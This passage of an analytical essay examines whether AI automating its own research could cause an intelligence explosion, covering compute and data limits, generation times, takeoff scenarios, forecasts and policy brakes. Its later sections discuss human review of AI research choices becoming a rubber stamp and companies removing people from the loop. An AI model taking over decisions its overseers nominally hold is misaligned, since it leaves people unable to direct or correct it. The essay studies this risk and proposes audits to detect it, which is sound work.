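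The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio would not bias the results if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies randomly give teams different amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

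### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why a laboratory might be able to work around a shortage of compute. One is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size.

This reply works only if experiments can stay the same size. The advances that reduce the compute needed for an old experiment also let the laboratory train a more capable flagship model on the same chips. If experiments have to grow in step with the flagship, each one still takes as much compute as before.

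The laboratory might learn enough from much smaller experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their model and find that a fixed reduction in experiment size does not change whether an explosion can happen. With experiments a thousandth of the size, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many, but that increase happens only once. To sustain an explosion, AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments.

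Choosing better experiments has a similar limit. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts, rank ideas more carefully, design more informative tests and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. But if 5% of experiments currently succeed, perfect selection can multiply the number of successes by at most 20. Any further gain would have to come from experiments that use less compute or from bigger improvements per success.

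If progress kept pace with it, a twentyfold increase would still bring more than a year and a half of progress, at today's pace, every month. These replies therefore count much more strongly against the view that scarce compute would hold AI progress near its current pace than against the view that the shortage would eventually stop progress from accelerating.

Eth and Davidson also think research could move towards work that needs little compute, such as better prompts, fine-tuning and the software that lets a model use tools. More speculatively, AI might design its successors directly instead of training them. But a fixed stock of chips would also remove a source of easy discoveries, since each increase in scale has let researchers try methods they couldn't test before. The Transformer, whose advantage grew with scale, may be an example.

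In practice, the stock of chips would probably grow. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model so that more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more compute and data. This loop could sustain acceleration even if the software loop alone were too weak. But they expect the wider economic loops to be slower, and manufacturers would still need months to make the chips.

### Data and the problem of checking results

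More compute may achieve little if AI developers run out of useful training data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might progress beyond human level, says that models are growing faster than the world's supply of useful new text. It cites an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Simply training each model on the previous one's output can make performance level off or get worse.

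One more careful way to use AI-generated data is to give a model extra time to improve its answers, then train the next model to produce answers of that quality immediately. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go this way. It used search to find better moves than its first guess, and training then improved the first guess. Simulations and the work of AI agents can supply further data. Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it.

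AlphaZero benefited from rules that always determined who had won. Most research has no such rules, and Genewein and colleagues identify this *evaluation problem* as one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. To keep improving in general ability, AI needs frequent, reliable feedback on a wide range of tasks, including those where it has already surpassed people. Developers would also have to produce this feedback faster as the loop sped up. Without it, AI might stop improving or get worse.

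AI can help with this too, by writing tests and helping people judge results faster. For some software, it can also prove mathematically that a change is correct. But Genewein and colleagues regard feedback that is general enough and also keeps AI safe as an unsolved problem.

The evaluation problem still matters after full automation, because full automation guarantees only that AI matches human researchers. To become better than the best of them at choosing research directions, AI would have to learn from decisions that take months to show results and that no person can reliably judge in advance.

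Eth and Davidson's simple example avoids this difficulty because it only needs more AI researchers of the same quality. A developer can check efficiency fairly easily by testing whether a new model matches the old one's scores with half the compute. But those scores may not cover everything that matters. If the new model were slightly worse at ranking research ideas, and no benchmark measured that skill, the developer would unknowingly replace its AI researchers with a larger number of less capable ones.

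Progress could also become uneven, because the loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms. In one version of the model by Cunningham and colleagues, algorithms could improve faster and faster while each improvement added less and less to AI's broader abilities. Forethought likewise doubts that even unlimited compute would make AI trained with current methods good at tasks whose results are hard to score.

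### Why infinity requires ever-shorter loops

In the growth equation, progress is continuous and every improvement helps research immediately. In reality, an improvement may help only after a training run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* examines what changes when each pass through the loop takes a definite amount of time.

Each trip adds a finite amount to the level of technology, A, so A can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many trips are completed by then. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough that all the trips together take a finite amount of time. If every trip takes at least a minute, A can't reach infinity on any date, however large the gain from each trip.

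The table gives three examples. Growth that reaches infinity on a particular date has a vertical asymptote, meaning its graph approaches a vertical line at that date.

| Generation time | Change in A on each trip | Vertical asymptote? |
|---|---|---|
| Always 3 months | A squares: 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 | No |
| 3 months, then 1.5, 1, 0.75 and so on (3 divided by the number of the trip) | Any finite gain | No |
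| 3 months, then 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and so on (half as long each time) | A rises by 1 | Yes, after 6 months |

In the second example, the generation time approaches zero too slowly, so the total time for all the trips is infinite. In the third, even tiny gains add up to infinity because there are infinitely many of them.

The first example grows faster than exponentially, with four trips in a year taking A from 2 to 65,536, but it never reaches infinity in finite time. In the standard equation, all faster-than-exponential growth does. Once trips take time, such growth normally stays finite at every date.

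Ruling out infinite progress is therefore little comfort. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did before.

The result also limits what anyone can learn from an estimate of r. Suppose AI capabilities grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. This growth is faster than exponential, but if the pattern continued it would not reach infinity in finite time. Forethought concludes that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth has an asymptote, since that depends on all later gains and generation times as well. It suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

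Eth and Davidson argue that training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it, because AI could shorten the training. If a training run takes two months and efficiency then improves 30-fold, a lab can use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run and a factor of 10 to train a larger model. Repeating this would give runs of about 60, 20, 7 and 2 days, and infinitely many runs would fit into 90 days. But even the two-day run would require a total efficiency gain of 27,000-fold, and each later run another 30-fold.

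The laboratory could also choose shorter training runs from the start. Companies now train for months partly because a better model is worth the wait. If software improved every few days, a model that took months to train would be out of date before it was finished.

Forethought accepts that AI could greatly shorten the generation time, but thinks it very unlikely that it could approach zero. An AI agent can rewrite the software around its own model in seconds, but those improvements soon run out if the model stays the same. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the most advanced technology for printing circuits onto chips takes decades. If the generation time reached a minimum and each trip around the loop still improved AI by the same percentage, growth would settle at a fast exponential pace and eventually level off.

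### Gains that do not survive the loop

Part of an improvement can also be lost as it passes through the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) calls the surviving share *operational closure*. A new method might do well in a small experiment but then fail a later evaluation, prove unsafe to run, or never be used in the next model. For example, the methods from Anthropic's April 2026 safety project had not yet carried over to a production model.

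Burtsev combines this share with two other quantities in a *reproduction number*, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = (share of the gain that survives × potential boost to research) / rate at which research gets harder

Suppose a small improvement in AI could make later research 10% more productive but also makes further discoveries 4% harder. If 60% of the productivity gain is realized, R is 6/4, or 1.5, and the effect of the improvement grows with each research cycle. If only 30% is realized, R is 3/4, or 0.75, and the effect shrinks toward zero.

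In this model, full automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration. A laboratory where people efficiently check and adopt AI's contributions could keep most of each gain, while a fully autonomous laboratory could lose most of it if its results were unreliable. In the simplest version of the model, hiring more researchers or buying more compute speeds up progress but leaves R unchanged. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that the loop sustains itself, and a loop that has just become self-sustaining may at first be hard to tell from an ordinary speed-up.

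Generation time, the time one trip around the loop takes, also limits growth. However fast the research itself becomes, the effect of an improvement can grow by a factor of at most R per trip. With an R of 1.5, it grows about fivefold in a year if the loop takes three months, and about 130-fold if it takes one month.

Burtsev's reproduction number, R, can exceed 1 for the whole industry even if it is below 1 for every company. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's, through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. Their combined R is 1.1. A company could therefore correctly measure its own R as below 1 while progress across the industry was accelerating.

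These numbers only illustrate the model, because nobody has yet measured R at a real company. Burtsev expects R to fall anyway as a particular approach to AI nears its limits and further improvements become harder to find. A period of rapid acceleration could then end even if AI still did all the research. A major new architecture or scientific advance could start another, but the AI systems doing the research would have to recognize that the old approach was yielding fewer improvements and choose a better one.

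## What this means for takeoff speed

The order in which AI takes over the steps of research affects how fast progress speeds up and how much warning outsiders get. Suppose AI halves the execution time every year for the team whose research cycle consists of 30 days of execution and three days of choosing what to do next. With a *gradual handover*, AI also takes over more of the choosing each year, so the choosing time halves too. With a *late handover*, people make every choice for five years and AI takes over the choosing in the sixth. With *no handover*, people always make the choices.

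| Years from the start | Gradual handover | Late handover | No handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 1 | 2× | 1.8× | 1.8× |
| 2 | 4× | 3.1× | 3.1× |
| 3 | 8× | 4.9× | 4.9× |
| 4 | 16× | 6.8× | 6.8× |
| 5 | 32× | 8.4× | 8.4× |
| 6 | 64× | 64× | 9.5× |

The team reaches the same speed whether the handover is gradual or late, but with a late handover most of the increase comes in the last year. Just before that, progress seems to be levelling off, because the team's annual gain in speed has fallen from 83% to 24%. Until the fifth year, nobody could tell from the team's speed whether a handover was coming.

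The example assumes that AI chooses as well as people do and that the team has enough compute for all its experiments. If the team had compute for only 12 times as many experiments as at the start, the late handover would raise its speed from 8.4 to 12 times the original, and the gradual handover would reach the same limit in the fourth year.

### When AI takes over direction gradually

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), a rough research note, separates two things people often mean by a fast takeoff. *Suddenness* is how long the change from human-driven to AI-driven progress takes, which could be anything from months to decades. The *initial speed-up* is how much faster progress is after the change than before it.

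Forethought doubts that automation will be extremely sudden, partly because new models take time to train and partly because AI will probably take over tasks a few at a time. It expects automation to be more gradual where tasks are varied, where developers have little data on them, and where each task takes a long time. It therefore expects automation to be more sudden in software research than in chip research, and most gradual in chip production.

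The same criteria suggest that AI will take over research direction more gradually than coding, partly because a company rarely learns how the ideas it rejected would have turned out.

Estimates of the initial speed-up in software range from 2-fold to 20-fold, and Forethought calls them very speculative. The workforce could grow far more, from hundreds of people to the equivalent of millions, but experiments and training would still take time. In interviews that Forethought cites, chip specialists similarly thought that an AI chip designer working 100 times as fast as people would make hardware progress only two to four times as fast over the following year.

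After full automation, the pace of progress depends on the returns to research. Chan and colleagues start from full automation with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months, roughly its recent pace. They average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. By then, a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

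That calculation includes no initial speed-up. If full automation immediately made research ten times as fast, the first doubling would take two weeks and the whole sequence would take less than two months. The returns are also uncertain. For two of the three fields, the 90% range includes values of r below 1, and if r is below 1, progress would slow down after automation.

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model covers the period before full automation. It uses *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. According to AI Futures Project, the model divides software and hardware research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. As effective compute grows, AI helps with more tasks, which makes effective compute grow faster.

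How gradual the takeoff is depends largely on the gap between the effective compute AI needs to do 20% of the tasks and what it needs to do all of them. If doing all of them takes 10,000 times as much, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, closing the gap takes four years, or less if automation speeds up the growth. If choosing research directions needs far more effective compute than any other task, the gap is wider and people stay involved for longer, but research is also moving faster by the time AI takes over that choice.

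With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost everything people can) would arrive in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updated inputs move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model was not designed to describe what happens after full automation.

### When direction comes last

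AI Futures Project's model assumes that AI first replaces a company's coding staff (the *automated coder*) and only later matches the best human researcher's research taste (the *superhuman AI researcher*). The time between the two depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when the automated coder arrives, and how quickly that taste improves.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group's August update made the dates slightly earlier. In it, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can and that no government slows them down.

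The August update relies most on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today and 20 for an automated coder, with the part above 1 doubling every five months. That part would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and points to May 2028.

The group adopted this method partly because its old one depended on how METR's time horizons would grow. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) had objected that changing one assumption about that growth could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The new method, the old one and an extrapolation of company revenue now give similar dates. AI Futures Project finds this somewhat encouraging, but admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed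 their existing views.

Kokotajlo doesn't expect a long gap between AI automating coding and AI setting the direction of research. In July 2026, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). That is about half a year after his median date for the full automation of coding, though the difference between two medians is only a rough guide to how long people would still set the direction once AI does all the coding.

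Takeoff could still be fast or slow. In December 2025, Lifland gave superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within a year of the automated coder and a 60% chance of arriving within three years. Some simulations went from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others the explosion stalled until the company got more compute. Halstead also worries that there are sequential steps that no model includes, so he sets a minimum takeoff time of six months in a quarter of his simulations.

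Automating the choice of research direction last does not have to cause a jump in speed. At the start of the 33-day example, an AI system that chose instantly would be worth using only if the team learned at least 91% as much from each experiment it chose as from one chosen by people. After five years, when choosing takes people three of every four days, 24% would be enough. A company that handed the choice to AI at that break-even point would notice no change in speed, because the extra experiments would only just make up for the worse choices. Progress would then speed up as AI's judgement improved.

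The jump in the table therefore happens only if AI's judgement improves abruptly, for example with a single new model, or if the company keeps people in charge long after AI has become good enough to replace them. I find the second easier to imagine, since a company might well do that for safety reasons.

### When judgement or compute stays scarce

AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects the speed-up to level off. In *Lossy self-improvement*, from his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development and that AI will automate engineering and then basic model research. But he thinks each round of self-improvement loses too much to friction for progress to take off.

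One source of friction is that automated research works best when it has a single score to improve. Lambert says the best researchers make many ideas work together, and that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, particularly without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML, which tried to automate model design, when he was a PhD student between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed his job.

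Lambert also thinks extra agents soon stop helping. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, and some can make good use of 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. AI systems could assign the tasks instead, but he expects them to run into the same problem, because similar models tend to propose similar solutions. He thinks the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take will ultimately limit progress.

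Lambert therefore agrees with the common claim that choosing the research direction is the step that matters, but he disagrees with AI Futures Project about whether AI will take it over soon. His strongest evidence is that improving one score is different from producing a model that people find more useful, a distinction that fits the results of the shadow evaluations. AutoML is weaker evidence, because its methods searched for better settings and could not read papers, write code or explain a failed run.

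He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on Epoch AI's index, where steady progress is a straight line. This is only weak evidence against his view, because the team in the table also speeds up more than eightfold before it levels off with no handover.

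Progress could also level off for lack of compute, even if AI's judgement is excellent. Davidson considers this the strongest objection to an explosion driven by software alone, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, which works on automating software engineering, told the outlet that automating research effort would be useful but would not drive enormous progress by itself. On this view, the supply of chips matters more than when AI takes over choosing the direction of research.

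### Which measurements would give early warning

The policy writer Dean Ball thinks outsiders could miss even a large acceleration. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he compares them to a bystander who sees one Bugatti pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300. The difference is huge to anyone in the car, but both look extremely fast to the bystander. AI progress is already too fast for most people to follow, so if automation only makes it faster, commentators may conclude that nothing has changed.

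In Ball's other scenario, the car learns to fly. The people at the wheel can explain how it flies, but the car did the work and built the joystick they steer with. He does not claim to know which scenario is closer to the truth, and he expects most of the change to happen out of public view.

The share of code written by AI would not help much in either case. It cannot exceed 100%, and AI could write all the code from the first year onwards whether humans hand over the choice of research gradually, late or never. Coding uplift has no such limit, but it also doesn't show who decides what the code is for. Kokotajlo guesses that AI's research taste will be improving significantly by the time AI makes coding ten or a hundred times as fast. If so, coding uplift would give some warning about AI's ability to choose research directions, but nobody has shown that the two are linked.

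A more useful number is the share of the research cycle spent waiting for people to make decisions. In the example, this share stays at 9% if people hand over the choosing gradually, but reaches 76% after five years if they keep doing all of it. Removing the wait at that point would immediately make the team about four times as fast. Outsiders could use this figure to tell how large a jump is possible.

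To judge how close the jump was, the outsider would also need to know how good AI's choices were. A company could have an AI system rank its planned experiments, then compare the ranking with the results and with its researchers' rankings. Halstead mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests AI research taste. In these, Claude Opus 5 did about as well as human experts on tasks with checkable answers. This suggests that a gradual handover may already be under way for the decisions that are easiest to score. But AI Futures Project does not yet use research taste to predict when the automated coder will arrive.

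Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Clark, want governments to consider requiring companies to report such information in a standard form to officials and outside auditors. To assess whether an explosion is likely, governments would need to know how far limited compute and data, long training runs, and tasks that resist automation slow progress. They would also need better estimates of the returns to research, which require data on how companies divide their research spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

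Chan and colleagues suggest detecting the start of an explosion by tracking the share of research contributions that come from AI and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. They also suggest that companies report where they use AI in high-stakes research decisions and how people oversee it. These reports would come closest to showing whether people or AI set the research direction, but they are also the hardest to quantify.

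Slow government responses could come too late. If progress speeds up gradually over six years, an annual report gives governments several chances to respond. If the handover comes late, the fifth report would show a slowdown and the sixth would describe an acceleration that had already happened. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that governments must prepare their responses in advance. For instance, governments could require adequate safety measures before a company continues, limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or develop ways to pause particular research in data centres.

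### Whether human direction would act as a brake

If automating the choice of what to research next is what turns steady gains into explosive ones, companies could in principle prevent an explosion by leaving that choice to people. But research could still speed up a lot, since the team in the example could still become almost 11 times as fast.

Competition would make it hard for one company to keep a promise to leave research direction to people, unless its competitors were bound by the same rule. After five years, a company that let AI choose its research direction could work about four times as fast as a rival that did not, provided the AI chose as well as the rival's people. Transformer notes that companies stand to gain a decisive advantage by automating first, which gives them a strong incentive to take people out of the loop.

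A company could also keep the rule on paper while AI made the decisions. Someone who approves 100 experiments in an eight-hour day has just under five minutes for each, and someone who approves 1,000 has less than 30 seconds. The research would no longer wait three days for a choice, so the rule would no longer slow it down, even though a person still signed off on every experiment.

An auditor could test for this by checking how often people reject or change the AI's proposals, or by adding a few bad proposals to see whether anyone notices. A low rejection rate would not prove that the reviewers were careless, because the proposals might be good, but missing most of the bad ones would be strong evidence of it. Reviewers would probably find such tests harder to pass over time because, as Chan and colleagues warn, people could lose the expertise to find problems as they become less involved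 in the research.

Lambert thinks people will always control who gets the most compute, because company leaders will not hand over billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems. But he does not think this would add much friction. Leaders could set a budget once a quarter and leave every decision within it to AI.

A limit on compute would be easier to enforce than a rule about who chooses what to research next, because inspectors can count chips. Kokotajlo's group proposes such a limit in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to prevent rapid intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. As a first step, a government might require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research.

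The group puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at only 5–20%. Government control also has risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except one it favours.

Any such brake also makes its eventual release more dangerous. Kokotajlo points out that the world would keep building chips during a pause, so if an agreement collapsed, companies might resume with ten or a hundred times as much compute. Plan A would therefore have countries destroy the data centres they had built since the agreement. A rule that kept people in charge of choosing research directions would create a similar potential for a sudden speedup as execution became faster. In the 33-day example, dropping the rule after five years would immediately make research about four times as fast, and dropping it after eight would make it about 27 times as fast.
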